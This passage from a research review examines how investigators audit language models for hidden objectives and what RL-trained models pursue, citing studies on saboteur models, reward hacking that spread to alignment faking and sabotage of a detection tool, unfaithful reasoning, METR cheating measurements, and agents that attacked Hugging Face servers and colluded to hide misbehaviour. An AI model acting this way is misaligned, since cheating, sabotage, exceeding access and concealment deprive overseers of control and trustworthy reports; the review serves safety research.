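| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

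These figures are generous, because the auditor could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

How a model learned its behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with document-trained models that had the weaker concealment training, compared with 22.2% for conversation-trained models that had the stronger kind. Using text completion with a helper, the auditor found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, whichever concealment method they had. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

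Tools that examine or change activations raised the success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger concealment training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the auditor. For example, one model had learned to write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder identified features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor responded with general questions about coding and puzzles.

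In other cases, the same tool, a sparse autoencoder, helped the auditor. With conversation alone, the auditor identified opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. That rose to 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features included AI governance and criticism of government, and to 15 of 16 with two of the prompting tools.

### What a human auditor adds

A person may notice evidence that an automated auditor overlooks. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A human auditor then had two hours to identify the saboteurs, and classified all five models correctly.

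The agent's own reports and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always mentioned the sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it averaged over thousands of conversations. The harmless models also behaved badly in various ways, so their average scores were similar to those of two saboteurs. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores.

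None of the saboteurs had been trained to evade an audit. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit would probably catch a current model that sabotaged its developers openly, and they leave concealed sabotage to future work.

### Reading an objective from activations

If a model won't reveal its objective, investigators can try to read it from the model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of language models to answer questions about activations in plain English. The investigator first runs the suspect model on a prompt and records its activations. The oracle then receives a question with some placeholder symbols in front of it. As it processes each placeholder, the investigator's code changes the oracle's own activation h to

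h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

where v is an activation from the suspect model. The scaling gives the added part the same length as h. The question can be about the suspect model's goal, or about anything else.

The oracle learns to do this from about a million examples with known answers. In some, the original model had instructions to behave in a certain way, and the oracle had to identify them. In others, the oracle had to judge whether a piece of text was positive, or predict which words came before or after it. All the activations came from the original model, so an oracle that finds a planted secret has generalised to a model it never trained on.

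One test used models that gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined a model's internals. In another test, the model followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. The oracle clearly improved on earlier methods in both tests, but it was still often wrong. It also isn't trained to express doubt, so it often gives a definite answer when it is wrong.

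If an investigator asks whether a model wants to please reward models, the oracle may say yes because the question makes that answer plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid this with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations without being asked a question. One language model turns an activation h into a short text, and a second turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training lowers the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to carry information about h.

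Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests on Marks and colleagues' model of a tool that describes a model's activations in words. Auditors with this tool but no access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Auditors without the tool succeeded in less than 3%, even with other tools for examining the model's internals. In a typical success, an automated auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations in which this appeared as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not the objective behind them.

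The natural language autoencoder had not been trained on the invented documents either, but it started as a copy of the audited model, which had been. Its training seems to have brought out knowledge that was already in the weights. The choice of layer also mattered, as descriptions of activations from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

The descriptions often contain false statements. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the text a model was reading, they found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Nobody can check claims about a model's motives this way. The training objective rewards descriptions for making reconstruction possible, which only indirectly favours true ones.

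Changing the activations gives stronger evidence that a feature matters. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test with three planted objectives, one of which was to promote an imaginary dessert. The method removes everything that features shared with other models can explain, then looks for features in the remainder. Suppressing the features it found reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero. The test used prompts already known to trigger each objective, so it shows that investigators can locate a behaviour they know about, which is easier than discovering one from scratch.

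### Would an unplanned objective be easier or harder to find?

The success rates would mean little for ordinary models if planted objectives were unusually easy to find, and there are good reasons to think that some are. Julian Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on a narrow topic leaves traces in a small, readable part of a model's activations, and that researchers can use simple methods to infer from these traces what the training data was about. An unplanned objective might emerge from many kinds of training at once and leave no such trace. Three teams in the original contest could also search data that described the planted biases, but there might be no document that describes an unplanned objective.

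Researchers have tried to make the tests more realistic by mixing narrow training data with ordinary conversations. For the secret-word models, ordinary conversations made up 90% of the data, and the oracle was right 21% of the time. Some information can therefore still be recovered after mixing, but an objective with a one-word answer is far simpler than any likely to emerge from the full training of a commercial model.

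On the other hand, planted objectives could be harder to find than unplanned ones, because researchers usually train the models to conceal them. Before concealment training, about half of the answers from the benchmark's document-trained models revealed the planted behaviour. An unplanned objective that the model has no tendency to hide might come up in ordinary conversation. That would not help investigators with a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them, but none of these experiments trained a model to do this.

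The most direct evidence comes from behaviours nobody planted. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary transcripts and tests what caused it. In one case, misleading parameter names seemed to cause a model's coding mistake. To test such an explanation, the system changes the prompt, samples 30 new answers and measures whether the behaviour becomes less common.

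They then asked a language model to predict the results of these tests. It always had the original transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Each of these tools had helped in an earlier game with planted behaviours, but none improved the predictions here. Their outputs usually included both the behaviour and its supposed cause, which were already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

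This result makes it risky to assume that tools that succeed with planted objectives will also succeed with unplanned ones. It doesn't test that assumption directly, though, because most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or unusual choices rather than signs of a lasting objective. The explanation for a coding mistake may also be easier to see in a transcript than a hidden motive. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the model can check the effect of a prompt change directly, whereas developers often use these tools on questions that can't be checked directly.

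### What a failed search shows

A failed search is more reassuring when the method is more likely to find a hidden objective that exists. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and uses a method that never raises a false alarm. If the method finds 87% of such objectives, as text completion with a helper did on the easiest models in the benchmark, a failed search lowers the probability to about 3%. If it finds 22%, the average on the hardest models, the probability falls only to about 16%.

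For a real model, the investigator doesn't know which of these success rates applies. Repeating the search may not help much either, because a method can miss the same objective every time. Suppose a method finds half of all objectives in 90% of runs and never finds the other half, so its average success rate is 45%. If each run had an independent 45% chance of success, five failures would lower the probability that the model has a trained-in objective from 20% to about 1%. Here they lower it only to about 11%, because they are no evidence against the objectives the method can't detect.

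Something similar happened in the benchmark. Using ordinary conversation, the auditor identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. It rarely noticed that one model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, because the model behaved normally with everyone else. When the auditor had the model write messages as a user, the model often claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A second method that fails for different reasons can therefore be more useful than repeating the first many times.

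An apparent success also needs checking. When Sheshadri and colleagues changed models' activations to make them more honest, the models often admitted to bad behaviour they didn't have, and the auditor followed false leads. All 56 of their models had a planted behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. Treutlein and colleagues included two harmless models for this reason. The human auditor cleared both but still gave each some chance of being a saboteur.

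## What do current language models pursue?

Developers first train an ordinary commercial model to predict text, mostly written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people or automatic graders score highly. They do not plant an objective in it for investigators to find. Several accounts of what such a model pursues fit most of its behaviour, because an answer that does a task well usually scores well too.

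### Rival accounts of one coding task

Suppose a user asks for a function that sorts dates, and a grader runs ten tests on the model's code. The model might be pursuing a high score. It might be pursuing the task as it understands it, which is to write code that sorts dates correctly. It might be pursuing something that correlated with both in training, such as reporting that all the tests passed. Or it might have no single aim, but several drives that are active only in some contexts.

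Unusual versions of the task can separate these accounts.

| What the model pursues | It could edit the tests | One test is wrong, so correct code fails | The user says that nobody will score the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | Edits them if the grader won't notice | Writes code that satisfies the wrong test | Makes less effort, unless it suspects a hidden grader |
| The task as it understands it | Leaves them alone | Writes correct code and reports the faulty test | Works as usual |
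| A report that all the tests passed | Edits them | Satisfies the wrong test | Still makes the tests pass |
| A bundle of drives | Varies with wording and setting | Varies with wording and setting | Varies with wording and setting |

Most published examples of cheating resemble the first two situations, where a model that pursues the score behaves much like one that pursues passing tests.

### Does reward become the target?

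Alex Turner (TurnTrout) argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that we shouldn't expect reinforcement learning to produce agents that mainly value reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

The essay is about policy gradient methods. In the simplest of these, if the agent takes action a in situation s and the reward is R, training changes the weights by

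ΔW = η · R · ∇log π(a|s)

The reward only sets the size of each training update, so a reward of 2 strengthens whatever produced the action twice as much as a reward of 1. Nothing in the formula gives the agent a concept of reward or a desire for it.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens those computations. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again and less likely to tidy up, so a robot that already cares about tidying has a reason to leave the button alone.

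Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. In the corridor, for example, selecting for reward also selected for going right.

Critics point out that policy gradient training can also produce a network that itself learns from reward. Suppose an agent plays many two-lever games, in each of which only one lever gives reward, and the agent sees every reward. Training favours a policy that tries both levers and stays with the one that gives reward. Anyone who faked the rewards could then steer the agent, so "get the reward" would be a good as-if objective for it. *Reward is the optimization target of capabilities* attributes the pressure towards reward to the people who design training methods, who keep the methods that achieve high reward. A commenter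 on that post doubts that this pressure is strong enough to produce policies whose goal is reward.

Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. He had reasoned that reward-seeking would have to start early in reinforcement learning, before an agent knows what reward is. But a language model has already learned about reward from text before this stage begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. His follow-up also suggests that models may learn from human writing that clever AI systems seek reward, and then imitate them. He still predicts that reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimiser unless someone instructs or trains it to be one. That prediction would fail only if a model chose reward over task completion in more than 70% of clear choices across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

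Hardcoding the outputs that a test expects would not count as pursuing reward itself. Turner calls this specification gaming, and says that nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is of this kind. He cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general tendency to pursue reward, but the model may often have missed the opportunity, or earlier training may have taught it to leave such code alone.

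### Behaviour that training selects

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 to predict which motivations training will produce. It applies to "cognitive patterns", meaning computations in a network that influence what it does. The patterns whose actions in training do most to get those same patterns selected should have the most influence on the deployed model. In *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen describes three kinds of pattern that should do well:

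- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or want something that leads to it, such as reward.
- Schemers have some long-term goal and want influence as a means to it.
- Kludges pursue a collection of substitutes that worked in training, such as hardcoding test cases and flattering users.

The intended motivation, doing the task honestly, is missing from this list because graders make mistakes. Suppose that only a cheat can get a good score in 10% of training tasks, and that each round of training multiplies a pattern's influence by its average score. An honest pattern averages 0.9 and the three dishonest kinds average 1. After 50 rounds, the honest pattern's influence relative to each of the others has fallen to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5% of its starting value. If only 1% of tasks have this flaw, it falls to about 61%. The three dishonest kinds keep their original proportions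 because they score equally, so which of them becomes strongest depends not on the reward but on how strong each was after pretraining and how easily the network can represent it.

The model therefore predicts cheating wherever it is rewarded, whichever of the three is responsible. The three should behave differently after deployment. A capable fitness-seeker would look for new ways to raise its score, and a schemer would try to gain power or disable oversight. Mallen doubts that a kludge would competently pursue a strategy very unlike anything that worked in training.

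He also says that the model leaves out the effects of an AI system's own reflection, which might be the main cause of its motivations, and that motivations could change during deployment as copies of the system communicate. Anders, in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, considers whether a reward-seeker would care about reward only in its current episode (a single attempt at a task) or also in later ones. He thinks reinforcement learning favours the first kind, which he considers more likely. He thinks it moderately likely that the second kind would survive by scoring well to protect its goals from further training. Both posts base their predictions on reasoning rather than measurements.

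### Fitting one utility function to a model's choices

If a model had a stable set of values, a single utility function should predict its choices. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes and repeatedly asked language models which of two they would prefer, presenting each pair in both orders. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², chosen so that the following formula matched the models' choices as closely as possible:

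P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utilities are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

A good fit isn't guaranteed, because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs and the formula has only 1,000 numbers to describe them. A good fit is therefore more informative than showing that a bottle cap maximises some utility function. The fit improved as models became more capable. Cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of sampled triples for the largest models, whereas random choices would produce them in 25%. When the largest models answered open-ended questions, they chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's fitted utilities were higher for lives in Pakistan than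 for lives in China, which in turn ranked above lives in the United States.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow. Their results are evidence that a large model's answers aren't arbitrary. But people's writing also ranks many outcomes fairly consistently, and a better text predictor should reproduce that ranking more accurately. The experiment also mostly measures what models say they prefer, which may differ from what they work towards in a long task.

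Preferences can also depend on how the question is put. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that leading models' preferences in the context of cultural values were highly unstable across presentation formats. Showing each pair of options in both orders removes the effect of order, because a model that always picks the first option then chooses each outcome half the time and is fitted as indifferent. It doesn't remove the effect of wording. If a model prefers x to y 70% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, the answers to each wording could fit a coherent utility function, but the two functions would rank x and y in opposite orders. That would be evidence for context-dependent drives, but a study with only one wording would find a single set of values.

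A question that allows only A or B also forces a model to choose when it has no preference. Suppose it picks A 55% of the time because of a minor association with a word. With enough repetitions, that slight bias shows up as a statistically reliable preference, and researchers who use it to calculate how many lives in one country the model treats as equal to one life in another may greatly exaggerate its importance.

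### Recovering a reward and measuring effort

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from a model's ordinary output instead of its answers about preferences. Jared Joselowitz and colleagues applied it to language models in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024). They trained a reward model on a balanced set of toxic and non-toxic comments, then fine-tuned small language models to score well on it. They inferred a reward from the fine-tuned models' text and compared it with the original. The best inferred rewards classified more than 80% of the comments correctly.

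A model's text can reveal a good deal about what its training rewarded. But the model may not pursue that reward, because a model with many separate habits of politeness would produce the same text. Joselowitz and colleagues also found that different rewards could explain the behaviour, as the identifiability theorems imply. They knew that toxicity was the relevant feature, but an investigator studying a commercial model trained on thousands of kinds of task wouldn't know which features to include. *IR³* (2026) uses a contrastive form of the method to detect and reduce reward hacking.

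Everitt and colleagues instead measure how much of its ability a model uses to pursue a goal that the experimenter has chosen. Suppose a model has to find the tallest of several blocks, and each measurement is off by about 1 cm. Averaging 16 measurements of each block reduces the typical error to 0.25 cm, while stopping after two leaves it at about 0.7 cm. If the model can measure and average well but stops after two, it isn't using its full ability to achieve the goal.

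Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks that required gathering information, sustained thinking and carrying out plans. Most models did worse than their performance on the separate parts implied they could, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. This counts against the view that the models single-mindedly pursue the assigned task. A model with competing drives, including one to finish quickly, would behave this way. But some models may lack the skill of combining several skills, which would explain part of the shortfall. The models tested also date from early 2025, and more recent agents can work on one problem for days.

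Tests of this kind can't distinguish a model whose goal is to complete the task from one that completes it for some other reason. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that good behaviour can also serve a misaligned objective, so it combines behavioural tests with an examination of the models' internal representations.

### Cheating that spread to other behaviour

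In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in additional training documents or in a prompt. One trick was to end the test program early so that it reported success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks.

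When the model learned to cheat during training, it also began to do worse on every test of misalignment. When researchers asked about its goals, about half its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs, though nobody had rewarded it for either behaviour.

A desire for high scores might partly explain the sabotage, since a worse detector would make future cheating easier, but a further experiment suggests that it isn't the full explanation. When a line in the training prompt presented reward hacking as acceptable, the model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Since the reward and the cheating were the same, the difference must come from what the cheating meant in context. A likely explanation is that human writing associates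 cheating against instructions with other bad conduct, and that training strengthened all of these behaviours together unless the prompt broke the association.

The results of ordinary safety training also suggest that the model's drives depend on context. After training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in similar conversations but remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. But a model that hid a single aim whenever it expected a check could behave the same way. The cheating arose in realistic training, but the researchers had first made sure that the model knew the tricks, so the experiment doesn't show how often commercial models develop these problems without such help.

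### How cheating changes a measurement

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mainly on how the evaluators counted cheating.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
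|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluators discard the four cheating attempts. METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol as a robust measure of what the model can do.

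METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the evaluation or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup. This is hard to reconcile with the view that the model simply pursues the task as instructed, but it is consistent with the model pursuing a high score, trying to pass tests, or having learned a habit of looking for shortcuts. METR adds that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect the rate. If small changes in wording had a large effect, that would favour a bundle of drives over a steady desire for the score, though a model might also cheat because it misunderstood an unclear rule.

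OpenAI also told METR about incidents from its internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the company had detected and shared such cases. It would be more worried if a future model appeared to misbehave much less, because the model might only have become better at avoiding detection. A falling rate of cheating is therefore weak evidence that what a model pursues has changed, unless researchers can show that they would still detect the cheating.

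### What written reasoning can show

Investigators often look for motives in a model's written reasoning, but that reasoning can be ambiguous. Turner points out that a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well, copying a phrase from writing about AI, seeking reward as a means to some other goal, or valuing reward for its own sake.

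The reasoning may also omit the real cause of an action. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, trained models in environments where a planted hint led to a rewarded wrong answer. In most of these environments, the models learned to exploit the hints almost every time but mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases. An explicit plan to fool a grader is still useful evidence, especially if the model carries it out, but the absence of such a plan is much less informative.

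### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for METR, covers about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

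Mistakes in the evaluation made many of the agents' tasks impossible. The agents soon found a way to work out the answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack was primarily an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, before the investigation, she had expected it to be mainly about stealing answers.

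An AI system analysed the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

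About 60 of the agents were motivated primarily by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or earlier attempts. Wijk and colleagues didn't have time to check these classifications carefully, and say the two motives were often hard to separate.

As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented the check on how agents obtained their answers, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they put enormous effort into defeating a check they had only read about. A fixed habit of submitting whatever passes would not explain that effort. The agents were therefore responding to their beliefs about how someone would grade them. *Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, a post written before the investigators reported, calls this motivation score-seeking. A score-seeking model tries to get a high score from whatever is grading its current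 actions, regardless of instructions or consequences.

The post also argues that OpenAI's training had probably never rewarded breaking into another company's servers. If so, the agents found a new way to pursue a goal they already had, which Mallen expects of a fitness-seeker but not of a kludge. But parts of the strategy may not have been new, since OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose.

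Some agents also ran experiments that risked ruining their chances on their own tasks, to get information for the other agents. Many of them believed they could no longer pass, so they may have thought they had little to lose, but at least one still had most of its working budget left. This suggests a drive to cooperate that is separate from the drive to score well. It might come from training that rewards teamwork, from imitation of how people behave in groups, or from a tendency to obey whoever gives orders.

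The agents' reasoning also showed some ethical concern. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one refused to take part for that reason. Another vetoed a plan to email a real person from a hacked account, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Such concerns rarely stopped the agents, but a model that optimised only its score would have had little reason to raise them.

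dbreunig (2026), in *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate*, objects that press reports exaggerated the agents' autonomy and played down the people who trained and tested them. On this view, the incident followed from abilities that companies deliberately build in. An agent trained to keep going when it is stuck will eventually try something forbidden if its task can't be done any other way. This explains the agents' persistence well. It is less good at explaining why they directed so much of it at the scorer, unless training had taught them that a task is finished when the scorer accepts it. In that case, the agents' understanding of the task and their desire for a score would have become very hard to tell apart.

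These agents never faced the choice in Turner's definition because so many of the tasks were impossible. They had no option to complete the task and forgo the reward, so nobody saw whether they would have preferred that. A better test would use tasks that the model can solve honestly with some effort, but that also offer an easy way to cheat. In some trials, the instructions would say convincingly that no score exists and that only the user's satisfaction matters. A model that stopped cheating in those trials would probably have been pursuing the score, while one that still faked a passing report would be pursuing something closer to the appearance of success.

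The post on score-seeking suggests another test, in which a copy of the model monitors the agents and earns its own score for accurate reports. A monitor that cares only about its own score should report the cheating. If it covers for the agents instead, it might be loyal to its copies, share a long-term goal with them, or have learned to cooperate in training. In the July incident, only between three and six of the agents whose records the investigators examined considered alerting a person, and none did. But the incident is not a substitute for this test, because nobody had given those agents the job of monitoring.
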